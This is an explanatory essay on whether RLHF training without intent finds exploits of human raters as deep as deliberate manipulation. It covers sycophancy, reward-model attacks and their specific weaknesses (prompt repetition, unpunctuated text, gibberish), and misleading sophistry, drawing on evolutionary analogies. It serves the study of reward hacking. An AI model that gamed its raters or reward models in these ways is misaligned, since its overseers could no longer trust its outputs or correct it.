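# Does selection without intent find exploits of human evaluators as deep as deliberate manipulation?

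## What is being compared: selection without intent and deliberate manipulation

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People called raters, or evaluators, compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely, even when they prefer it for reasons other than quality. This weakness is well known, but researchers disagree about how much harm it does. Some expect it to produce models that fool people as thoroughly as a skilled manipulator would. Others expect mostly simple tricks, such as long answers, a confident tone and compliments.

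Two chatbots may use identical words to tell a user that her weak business plan is excellent, but for different reasons. Nobody instructed the first to praise her. During training it gave both blunt and warm answers, raters slightly preferred the warm ones, and after many rounds it praised users habitually. Roughly the same thing happened to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. The company that runs the second chatbot has instructed it to praise the user's ideas so that she will agree to the paid plan. This chatbot can use her replies to work out which compliments please her and choose the next one accordingly.

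Both chatbots show sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes their answers less accurate or their advice worse. Selection without intent produced the trained flatterer. This process keeps and multiplies whatever scores well, though nobody designs or foresees what that will be. The instructed flatterer practises deliberate manipulation, which is influence that a person or a model plans in order to get round the target's judgment.

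### Training on human approval

This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters see two or more of its answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these judgments. This second model takes any answer and returns a single number, which is high if raters would probably approve. It replaces the raters in the last step, which needs far more verdicts than people could supply. In that step, the developers train the policy, which is the chatbot itself, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy writes a batch of answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts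 the policy to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a policy that chases it too far gets worse. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With that penalty in place, the ideal end point of training has an exact form, which Lambert derives:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

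Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, whatever the reasons for that reward.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards from programs that check the answer, without human raters. The question of fooling people arises when the score comes from a person or from a model that imitates human judgment.

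In those cases a rater has the text of an answer and limited time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who assess a program by reading it and cannot tell whether it will run. They can reward only signs of working code, such as tidy structure and well-placed comments. Such signs are usually reliable, which is why RLHF improves models at all, but how reliable they are depends on the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can easily judge whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule is hard to write down. It contrasts this with tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment errs systematically. It puts much scientific research in this second group, giving the example of nineteenth-century physicists who widely accepted a luminiferous ether, a medium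 that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence.

### The intent-free attack argument

From here it takes four short steps to reach a worrying conclusion.

1. Raters make systematic errors.
2. Some outputs exploit those errors. An exploit is a feature of an output that raises a rater's approval without raising the quality the rater is meant to judge.
3. Training raises the probability of whatever wins approval.
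4. So training finds exploits.

The outcome resembles an attack on the raters with no attacker behind it, hence the name "intent-free attack argument".

It matters that the errors are systematic. If raters slipped at random, their mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons and leave the policy little to learn from, but models are good at learning regular patterns of error. In experiments where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, the student avoids some of the teacher's errors but not all. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the errors that persist: a simple rule such as "agree with the user" accounts for a lot of the feedback at once, which makes it attractive to learn. There is little doubt that human reviewers also make systematic errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases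 can produce them even under oversight schemes designed to let people check models more capable than themselves.

Training amplifies whatever raters approve because a comparison records which answer won but not why. *Alignment Tampering* describes a scenario in which a model's better-written answers also happen to favour a certain brand. Annotators choose them for the writing, the reward model cannot separate the writing from the brand, and further training amplifies both. Best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, has the same effect. The paper's experiments amplified biases ranging from a favoured keyword to sexist propaganda. In the brand scenario, the bias is amplified even though annotators pick the better answer in every comparison.

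An invented example shows how selection can exploit an evaluator without anyone intending it. A rater marks proofs of thirty steps each. She checks twenty-seven steps properly but never looks closely at the other three, which begin "by symmetry". A model writes a thousand proofs. A hundred are correct, and the other nine hundred contain one bad step each, spread evenly over the thirty positions. She catches 810 of the false proofs and passes the other ninety along with the hundred correct ones. Nearly half of the proofs she approves are wrong, and in each of those the error is in one of the three steps she does not check closely.

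Now suppose the model is trained on her verdicts, with a reward of 1 for an approved proof, 0 for a rejected one, and β set to 0.5. By the formula, the ratio of approved to rejected proofs rises by a factor of about 7.4. Correct proofs go from 10% of the output to 33%, as the developers hoped, but proofs with a mistake in her blind spot also go from 9% to 30%. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts, climbs from 10% to 45%, although she is as careful as before and the model's proofs contain no new kind of mistake. The problem is worse for harder theorems. If only ten of the original thousand proofs are correct, she also approves ninety-nine false ones, so nine in ten of the proofs she approves are false even before training.

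Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that optimising for human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They assume throughout that the models are not trying to sabotage anything. They grant that many errors in current models' research, including compelling but false mathematical proofs, are still relatively easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks.

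Christiano's *What failure looks like* made the argument in March 2019, before ChatGPT. It described a slower failure than a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or can build a good model of Bob and search for whatever will persuade him. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder to do by trial and error, because success can't be measured quickly. Christiano worried that, because machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, it would get better at persuading people faster than at helping them find out what is true.

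Later papers state the conclusion more strongly. *Institutional AI* (2026), drawing on a 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues, says that a system trained on approval learns whatever strategies maximize approval, including manipulation and deception when they are effective. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User\* Feedback* describes the same incentive to use "any available means", but says that researchers had until then documented only relatively mild sycophancy as a result.

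That concession points to the weak spot, which is the ambiguous claim that "training finds exploits." Hardly anyone denies that training finds some exploits. Critics reject the stronger premise that it finds the deep ones as well as the shallow ones. They argue that the search is local and mostly improves on answers the model already gives. In the example of the proofs, mistakes in the blind spot made up 9% of the output from the start, and training only had to make them more common. A real training run covers only the answers the policy happens to write, whereas the formula for the ideal policy covers every possible answer. Lambert uses this limit on real training to explain why reinforcement learning changes so little of what a model already knows.

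Christiano granted part of the objection in the discussion under his essay, where he considered a model that corrupts the sensors through which people watch it. He wrote that most plausible routes to this outcome pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognize and give a low reward. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

An undirected process can get past the obvious finds, in small steps, to things no expert had thought of. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which learning systems surprised their builders, and mostly leaves out staged tests of manipulation. In one case, from 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, defied conventional wisdom with a successful move on the fifth line, where players learn from childhood to use the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind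 attributes such moves to millions of "micro discoveries" that build on one another. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, first rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with better ones. However, the winner of a Go game is always clear, and AlphaGo Zero could play itself for forty days, whereas a reward model's scores are noisy and developers penalize the policy for straying from its starting point. The collection also includes only surprises that somebody thought worth recording, so it shows that deep finds occur but not how often.

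### Measuring the depth of an exploit

Answering this question requires a definition of "deep." Three measures cover most of what people seem to mean by it: how much the exploit shifts raters' judgments, whether it survives careful inspection, and how closely it is fitted to the particular rater. An exploit can score high on one measure and low on another, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. A good reply takes 40 words. A padded reply gives the same facts in 250 words, with three headings and a reminder to wash the pan. If raters preferred the padded reply in 65 of 100 comparisons, where 50 would mean the padding had no effect, that would be a sizeable shift for something so crude. Careful reading would remove the effect, since a rater who crosses out every sentence that adds nothing is left with the short answer. The padding also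 isn't tailored to any particular rater, and would work on most raters and most questions.

The false proof is almost the opposite case. The rater trusts steps that begin "by symmetry", so putting the one bad step there turns a certain rejection into an acceptance, the largest possible shift. The exploit is completely fitted to her, and a colleague with different habits might see the mistake within a minute.

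Careful inspection is hard to use as a measure here because the result depends on who inspects and with what tools. The rater could reread the false proof as attentively as she can and pass it again, because she would focus on the same twenty-seven steps. Proof-checking software would reject it at once. A reasonable standard is the same rater with more time and the ordinary tools of her trade. By that standard, the extra time would not expose the error, and whether the tools would expose it depends on whether people in her position normally run a checker.

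Oversight researchers have tried to design around blind spots of this sort. The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is about debates between two AI systems before a human judge who gets some fraction ε of questions wrong. The aim is to find rules under which a debater can win only with an argument that would survive errors on that fraction of questions. A thirty-step argument that fails if any one step is wrong does not qualify. A reader asked how anyone could measure ε experimentally when many of the questions have no known answer to check the judge's against.

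The same difficulty affects the study of exploits in general. An exploit that survived every available inspection would look like a good answer, so nobody would count it as an exploit. Known cases therefore tend to be shallow. Experimenters can partly correct for this by using tasks with known answers and hiding those answers from the raters, which makes it possible to measure a false positive rate.

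The measures also interact with how RLHF pools judgments, because a reward model learns from many raters. If one rater in twenty trusts symmetry steps and the rest check them, an error in such a step gains approval from only 5% of the raters, and the policy has more to gain from padding, which works a little on everybody. Closely fitted exploits are well rewarded when the policy can infer from the prompt what kind of person is judging, or when the raters share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared biases among reviewers to be common in AI safety research. An exploit of a shared blind spot can be well fitted to raters as a group without being fitted to any one of them.

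### Equal in effect and equal in mechanism

If the trained flatterer and the instructed flatterer win over the same share of users, and users take equally long to notice the flattery, the two chatbots are comparable in effect. Whether they are comparable in mechanism depends on whether each one represents the user, predicts her reaction and chooses its words for that reason. Christiano's two ways of winning Bob's vote differ in this respect. Trial and error keeps whatever worked on people like Bob, while a good model of Bob can produce an approach that nobody has tried.

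One way to tell the two chatbots apart is to change the user. If the new user dislikes compliments, the chatbot instructed to flatter can drop the praise and try to seem frank. The trained one, if it has only a habit of praising, will keep doing it and lose her approval. With the original users, there may have been no measurable difference between the two. A finding of equal effect therefore holds for the people in the study and may not carry over to others, whereas knowing the mechanism would support a guess about users the model has not encountered.

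How a model comes to mislead people also affects how well it can be detected. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes unintended sophistry, which arises from training on approval, from intended sophistry, which researchers build into a model, for example as a backdoor triggered by a certain cue. In that work, probing, a leading method for detecting intended sophistry, did not generalize to the unintended kind. If this result holds generally, two models could mislead people equally often, but probing would detect only one of them.

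A model instructed to manipulate may also plan to do so but plan badly, misjudging its reader and persuading fewer people than plain padding does. How strong the effect is, therefore, is poor evidence of whether a model was planning.

Selection can also produce a planner. If modelling the rater wins more approval than any fixed habit, training will favour policies that model the rater, provided it finds them. The resulting policy plans its influence, so it falls under deliberate manipulation as defined above, even though nobody intended that outcome. It need not be scheming, a term Bowkis and colleagues reserve for a model that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Under their definition, a model can game its reward in isolated cases without scheming.

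## How far training by policy gradient can search

Developers usually train chatbots with policy-gradient algorithms, which learn from the answers the model happens to write. How far this training can move the model from its existing habits depends on how rare an exploit is in its answers at the start and whether raters reward the steps that lead up to the exploit.

### One step of training

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a common policy gradient algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates eight answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less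 likely.

Suppose one of the eight answers contains a trick that earns a reward of 1, while the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the normalized reward is +2.65 for the answer with the trick and −0.38 for each of the others. If none of the eight contains the trick, all the normalized rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, however well the trick would have scored.

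Training reaches a little beyond the answers it samples, because all answers share the same parameters. Rewarding compliments about essays will probably make compliments about poems more likely too, including some that the policy has never written. The effect is mostly limited to answers similar to those the policy already gives.

### How fast a strategy spreads

Let p be the share of the policy's answers that use a certain strategy, r the average reward of those answers, and r̄ the average reward of all answers. In an idealized version of training, the share changes according to a simple law:

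dp/dt = p(r − r̄)

Here t measures the amount of training. A strategy spreads if it earns more reward than the average, and it spreads faster the more common it already is. Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe the share of a population that carries a trait, with reproductive success in place of reward.

If the trick earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then r̄ equals p and the trick's share follows an S-shaped curve. A trick that starts at one answer in a thousand reaches half of all answers after 6.9 units of training, and one that starts at one in a billion takes 20.7 units. Making the trick a million times rarer only triples the training time, because that time grows with the logarithm of the trick's initial rarity.

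The law holds for the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The plain softmax gradient is much slower for rare strategies. A softmax policy gives each strategy an adjustable score and converts the scores into probabilities. A rare strategy's score rises slowly because the policy seldom samples it, and a given rise in the score adds very little to a tiny probability. In the same example, the plain gradient takes about 500 units if the strategy starts at a probability of one in a thousand, and about 500 million if it starts at one in a billion. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a lone success a bigger push and shortens the delay somewhat.

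### Rare tricks and stepping stones

The growth law also treats p as a smooth quantity, whereas a real run draws a limited number of answers. Zhang and colleagues scored eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, or 512 answers. At that rate, a million answers take nearly 2,000 steps, and a trick with p = 10⁻⁹ has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among them. If it did appear, one small update would leave it so rare that the next million answers would probably not contain it. The main obstacle is therefore discovering the trick. Once the policy samples it regularly, its rarity is a minor obstacle, at least under the natural gradient.

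A trick is far easier to discover if it can be split into separate parts. Suppose a nurse rates a chatbot's medical advice, and the chatbot can fool her by supporting wrong advice with an invented guideline. To fool her, the answer has to cite the guideline, give an exact percentage from it, and attribute it to her professional association. At the start of training, each part appears independently in one answer in a thousand, so all three appear together in one in a billion.

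If only the combination of all three parts wins the nurse over, a run of a million answers will almost certainly miss it. If each part wins some approval by itself, each turns up about a thousand times, often enough for training to reinforce it. Once each part appears in half of the answers, one in eight contains all three. Training can therefore reach the combination without anyone having thought of it. Biologists explain complex organs in a similar way, by intermediate stages that were useful in themselves.

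All of the advantage comes from discovery. If each part alone earned a full point more than the average answer, and the parts spread one after another, they would take 3 × 6.9 = 20.7 units of training, the same amount the growth law gives for the whole trick starting from one in a billion.

Raters can also prevent training from building up an exploit one part at a time. If the nurse distrusts exact percentages from sources she doesn't recognize, training would make those percentages rarer. If their share fell tenfold before the other parts had spread, the full trick would start from a probability of one in ten billion. Christiano's hope that raters would catch early hints of corruption relies on obstacles like this. A more capable model might overcome some of them by producing the parts together from the start, which amounts to a higher p.

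The penalty for drifting from the starting model separately limits how common the trick can become. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier example of the proofs, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the trick's odds by 7.4, so even ideal training would leave it at about seven answers in a billion. To fill half the output, the trick would need a reward about 10.4 higher than that of ordinary answers. Stepping stones don't change the required advantage, because the ideal policy depends only on the starting model, the rewards and the penalty, not on the route training takes. But developers can weaken the penalty, and Zhang and colleagues switched it off.

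### Best-of-n as a one-round search

Best-of-n has no such accumulation, because the policy stays as it is. Picking the best of n answers can multiply the probability of any particular answer by at most n. Researchers usually measure how far the selected answers have moved from the starting policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more often selection produces an answer than the starting policy did. If no two answers tie, it comes to

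KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 12, the number of drafts in one experiment on persuasion, the divergence is about 1.6. It rises to 5.9 for a thousand drafts and 19.7 for a billion. One round would need around a billion drafts to have a good chance of containing the nurse trick. Three rounds of a few thousand drafts each could produce it part by part, provided that each part increased the reward and that developers retrained the policy on each round's winner before starting the next.

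Quality tends to decline as this distance grows. Zhang and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that true reward falls predictably as an RLHF policy moves away from its starting point.

### Why critics expect the search to stay local

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to picturing a trained model as seeking reward. "Loss functions chisel circuits into networks", Turner writes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022). On this view, a reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded answer and does little to strengthen computations that never ran. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning reaches the best possible policy, but Turner points out that their conditions fail in the real world, where no sensible learner tries everything. Turner also quotes Richard Ngo, who argues that an objective shapes a model through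 the samples drawn from it, so people should worry less about its extreme optima.

Turner is 95% confident that graders would give high scores to some inputs unrelated to what people wanted to grade. In the essay, the danger comes from building a model that cares about its evaluations, because it would search for those inputs, while a model that cares about the task itself has no reason to.

This argument is mainly about motive, and it leaves a good deal of room for exploits. Raters' approval produced the trained flatterer's habit, even though the flatterer isn't seeking approval. Turner accepts that models often find unintended solutions, but distinguishes this from pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner has also conceded that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so RLHF could reinforce thoughts about it. This weakens the case that the search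 is local, because a policy that thinks about what the rater will accept can consider and discard many approaches before it writes one answer. The number of sampled answers then no longer limits how many approaches it tries.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose offer another reason for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) quotes their discussion of an AI that secretly plans to kill someone. They argue that gradient descent would make the plan less likely, because training could turn the circuitry behind it into "circuits that directly improve performance". By the same reasoning, a chatbot would not keep circuitry for studying its raters' weaknesses if that circuitry did not increase its reward. But it might well increase reward when raters can be fooled, so the argument is weaker against manipulation of raters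 than against secret plans that have no effect on reward.

Byrnes objects that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. His main complaint is that the essay he is criticizing assumes future AI will resemble today's language models. For systems trained like those models, he finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, along with many pessimistic claims. Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's own essay that the argument needs only "white-box optimization", meaning developers adjust the network's internals directly instead of relying on incentives or instructions.

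*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, comes closer to the intent-free attack argument. It points out that RLHF makes exploiting the overseer part of the training objective, and rates the incentive to do so as high and the policy's ability to do it as medium. For imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations, it rates the incentive as low. It also suggests that human feedback during training may come too slowly to stop a policy that is exploiting its reward model, or that the policy may learn to trick the people giving the feedback. Yet it grants the critics' central point, that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which makes the small adjustments to the model's parameters during training).

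### Does training go beyond the starting model?

Research on mathematics and code can test how local the search is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) describes experiments in which models had many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts, often hundreds, the starting models overtook them. The paper concludes that training mostly made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

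Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Because a penalty limited how far the policy could drift from a reference model, they periodically reset that reference so the policy could keep changing. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt. Gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest.

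Both results are consistent with the growth law. A model that finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts has about a 97% chance of failing 256 times in a row, but a training run that samples a million answers would contain about a hundred successes. A model can therefore fail every attempt in a test and still find the solution during training. Short runs mostly amplify solutions that are already common, while longer runs with a looser penalty give the model time to find rarer ones and build on them.

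Both studies used tasks with checkable answers and no human raters, so they are probably weak evidence about how easily training finds exploits. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem typically gives no credit for a promising wrong approach. A reward model scores every answer, and it can score a wrong answer slightly higher for looking slightly more convincing. Training on approval may therefore have more intermediate steps to reward on the way to an exploit than training with a checker has on the way to a difficult proof. Noise in the scores can reduce this advantage by hiding the small differences between those steps.

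### Deliberate attacks on reward models

Researchers can also search for a reward model's weaknesses on purpose, which gives a direct comparison with ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking policy against a target reward model with the help of a second reward model. To earn a good reward, an answer first had to score higher on the target than the starting model's answers did on average. The reward was then the target's score minus the second model's score, with the second score weighted eight to twelve times as heavily. The attacker thus learned to write answers that the target scored highly and the second model scored very low.

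For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary training for three times the length that gave the best results, to see what exploits it would find. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacking answer to a second answer but the judges preferred the second. Four human annotators, who did not know which method had produced each answer, judged 50 samples per method.

| Target reward model | Over-long ordinary training | Deliberate attack |
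|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The gap was even wider in a test with a simulated standard of quality. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer's true quality fell roughly in the bottom few percent of the starting model's answers. Over-long training produced such answers on about 1% of new prompts, while the deliberate attack did so on all of them. They observed that the over-trained policy often wrote good answers with "only minor quirks", such as excessive formatting.

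The attacks exposed a different weakness in each target. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork's model carried over only weakly to the other two, and attacks on the Nemotron models did not carry over from one to the other.

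These results support the critics on what ordinary training tends to find, but they are weaker evidence of how far it can search. Both methods used reinforcement learning, and neither policy needed any intention to deceive. Ordinary training rewards any high score, including one that a good answer earns, while the attack rewarded only undeserved scores. The attack's answers only had to beat the starting model's average, and many might have lost to a really good answer in an ordinary run.

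Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing how far the search can reach, because they rewarded the policy only for the target's score. However, they pushed its output out of ordinary language. The policy wrote a normal answer, a fixed rule replaced each token (a word or piece of a word) with another, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. In one version, the rule was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. They trained the policy with GRPO to raise the score, without a drift penalty.

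Before training, the 800 shuffled answers to 100 test prompts scored −18.15 on average, and nine of them (1.1%) scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, all 800 answers did, averaging +43.78 to GPT-5's +17.48. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages, and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's answer scored 30.63.

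Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model did not score nonsense highly in general. Training had to find particular patterns, and some of them worked only as a whole. In another version of the attack, the researchers scored truncated answers. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, but adding the last 256 raised the average to more than +30. Policy-gradient search can evidently move far from normal text when it starts from unusual text and has no penalty for straying. The locality that critics describe is therefore partly a result of how developers set up RLHF, starting with a model that writes fluent text and penalizing departures from it.

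This gibberish is deep in that it shifts the reward model's judgment enormously and fits that model closely, but anyone who glances at it can see that something is wrong. An attack on a reward model threatens human judgment only if people would make the same mistake, and the three weaknesses that Bukharin and colleagues found are mostly ones that people notice. Other AI judges may be less reliable than people. On the 70B Nemotron model, human annotators counted 83% of the deliberate attacks as successful, while the judge Llama 405B counted only 24%. The researchers suspect that the attacks fooled some of their AI judges too.

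Making an evaluator better doesn't necessarily close such gaps. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. The same exploit worked on two other Go programs. FAR.AI's researchers speculate that people may have similar weaknesses, which are harder to find because experiments on humans are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain as they can a network.

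Deliberate search also helps defenders. Bukharin and colleagues added about a thousand of the attacking answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, then repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the retrained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with conventional RLHF.

### What each side predicts

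Both sides expect that simple tricks the starting model already produces often will spread early in training. Finding more of them after training is therefore weak evidence for either side.

The critics expect longer training to produce mostly more of the same habits, applied to nearly everyone, and they expect careful raters to notice them. Clever deceptions should remain rare unless somebody sets out to find them, as the attackers of reward models did. A process with vastly more trials and no penalty for drift, such as biological evolution, could find much deeper exploits without contradicting the critics' view.

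If the intent-free attack argument is right, exploits should become more elaborate with further training wherever each added part increases approval on its own. The policy should also learn to treat raters differently when the prompt reveals who is judging. Where raters share a blind spot, wrong answers should become harder for them to catch, even though they check as carefully as before. The last prediction is the easiest to test, by comparing the raters' false positive rate before and after training.

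## Evolution in nature and in simulation

Natural selection has no intent, but it has acted for millions of years on organisms whose reproduction depends on another animal's judgment. A warbler deciding whether to keep a strange egg is doing roughly what a rater does in RLHF. If selection alone can produce deep exploits of a judge, the best evidence should come from organisms that depend on fooling one.

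### Orchids and male wasps

Several hundred Australian orchids rely on male thynnine wasps to carry their pollen. According to *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps*, the female wasps spend most of their lives underground and climb onto low vegetation to release a scent when they are ready to mate. The first male to reach a female carries her to a source of nectar. Orchids that release the same scent attract the males too. A male tries to mate with the flower, pollen sticks to him, and he carries it to the next flower that fools him.

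Scent is the main cue that attracts males, but in many species it isn't the only one. The dark bumps on *Chiloglottis* orchid flowers give off the scent and, according to *Conserved pigment pathways underpin the dark insectiform floral structures*, also imitate the look and feel of a female. Hammer orchids have an insect-like petal on a hinge. When the male tries to fly away with it, the hinge swings him against the part of the flower that holds the pollen.

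Researchers have tested the role of scent by placing synthetic versions of the compounds in the field and watching whether males came. *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* reports that such tests have confirmed the chemical mimicry in a growing number of species, but still only a tiny fraction of the hundreds known.

The orchid's deception is about as deep as an exploit gets on all three measures. The wasp, which is the judge here, tries to mate with a plant it would otherwise ignore. The deception survives inspection by smell, sight and touch, at least for long enough to move the pollen. It is also closely fitted to a species of wasp, though not to any individual. *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida* notes that these orchids often have a single pollinator species, and that close relatives usually exploit different ones. The orchid can't have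 planned any of this, because a plant has no nervous system.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

A wasp loses little by visiting a flower, but a bird that accepts a common cuckoo's egg can lose its whole brood, because the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest. Hosts therefore have good reason to inspect their eggs.

Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, measured how well reed warblers do this at Wicken Fen in eastern England. They added one painted resin egg to each nest. Some resembled the warblers' own eggs. Others were plain blue, or grey with brown speckles, like the eggs of cuckoos that specialize in other hosts. At some nests, the researchers first showed the warblers a model of an adult cuckoo. The table gives the number of eggs the warblers rejected.

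| Years | Eggs unlike the warblers' own | Eggs like the warblers' own | Eggs like the warblers' own, after a model cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 | 1 of 25 | 9 of 23 |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 | 6 of 39 | 5 of 30 |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 | 3 of 26 | 1 of 14 |

In the 1980s, warblers rejected 74% of the fake eggs that looked unlike their own, but only 4% of those that looked similar. Birds with a reason to be suspicious rejected 39% of the good copies. Cuckoos then became scarce, laying in 24% of the nests in 1985 but only 1% in 2012. Over the same period, the warblers stopped rejecting most of the obvious fakes. Rejecting eggs put their own at risk, and in about half of the ejections in 1985–86, the pair also lost at least one of its own eggs. Thorogood and Davies conclude that warblers adjust their defences to the risk around them.

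African cuckoos, which lay in the nests of fork-tailed drongos, have gone further in mimicking their hosts' eggs. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found almost no average difference between the two species' eggs. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern identified the species correctly only about two times in three, and the researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

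Drongos nevertheless seem to reject most cuckoo eggs. Each female lays eggs with her own colour and markings, which stay the same all her life, so a cuckoo's egg can look exactly like a drongo egg and still not match the eggs in a particular nest. Lund and colleagues swapped eggs between drongo nests in 114 experiments and used the results to model when a female rejects an egg. The model predicts that drongos reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. If every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the figure would be 35.9%. The exact numbers are uncertain, since the sample contained only 28 independent cuckoo eggs, but the gap is large. The researchers estimate that a female African cuckoo produces about one chick that survives to fledging every four years.

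After hatching, the cuckoo exploits its hosts mainly through sound. A common cuckoo chick grows up alone in a reed warbler's nest and needs as much food as a whole brood. In the 1990s, Davies and other colleagues replaced broods with a single blackbird or thrush chick, about the size of a young cuckoo. The parents brought it roughly as much food as they would bring one warbler chick. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's rapid begging calls, they brought the same chick as much as they would bring a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood had the same effect.

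This exploit doesn't work on every bird. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that exaggerated calls reduced the care given by a host that the parasite seldom uses. In Australia, superb fairy-wrens abandon the cuckoo chick at 40% of nests, according to zoologists at the University of Cambridge, and do so more often if its call sounds wrong. In Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, selection has produced an ability to fit the exploit to the host within one lifetime. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* recounts that when researchers moved chicks of this species from fairy-wrens to another host, the chicks gradually changed their calls to match the new host's young.

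### Cats, dogs and the people who keep them

Cats and dogs are a closer parallel to chatbots because people judge them, but the evidence that selection shaped their appeal is much weaker.

For *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues recorded ten cats purring for food and in other situations, then played the recordings at equal volume to 50 people. Listeners judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. These purrs contain a high-pitched component, at about 220 to 520 hertz, which resembles a meow or a baby's cry. When the researchers resynthesized the purrs without it, listeners found them less urgent, which is fairly convincing evidence that this component is the cue. McComb and colleagues suggest that it exploits a sensitivity that people have because they care for infants.

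It is less clear how cats acquired the purr. In *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne writes that cats might have evolved it or might each learn it, and that hand-rearing kittens away from their mothers could show which. The University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation* favours learning, because not all cats make the sound and it seems to develop mostly in those that live one-on-one with an owner, where it is likely to get a response. The study had no wildcats for comparison. It measured how urgent the purrs sounded, but not whether owners fed the cats sooner or whether the cats were less hungry than they sounded, so it can't distinguish exploitation from a hungry cat's effective request for food.

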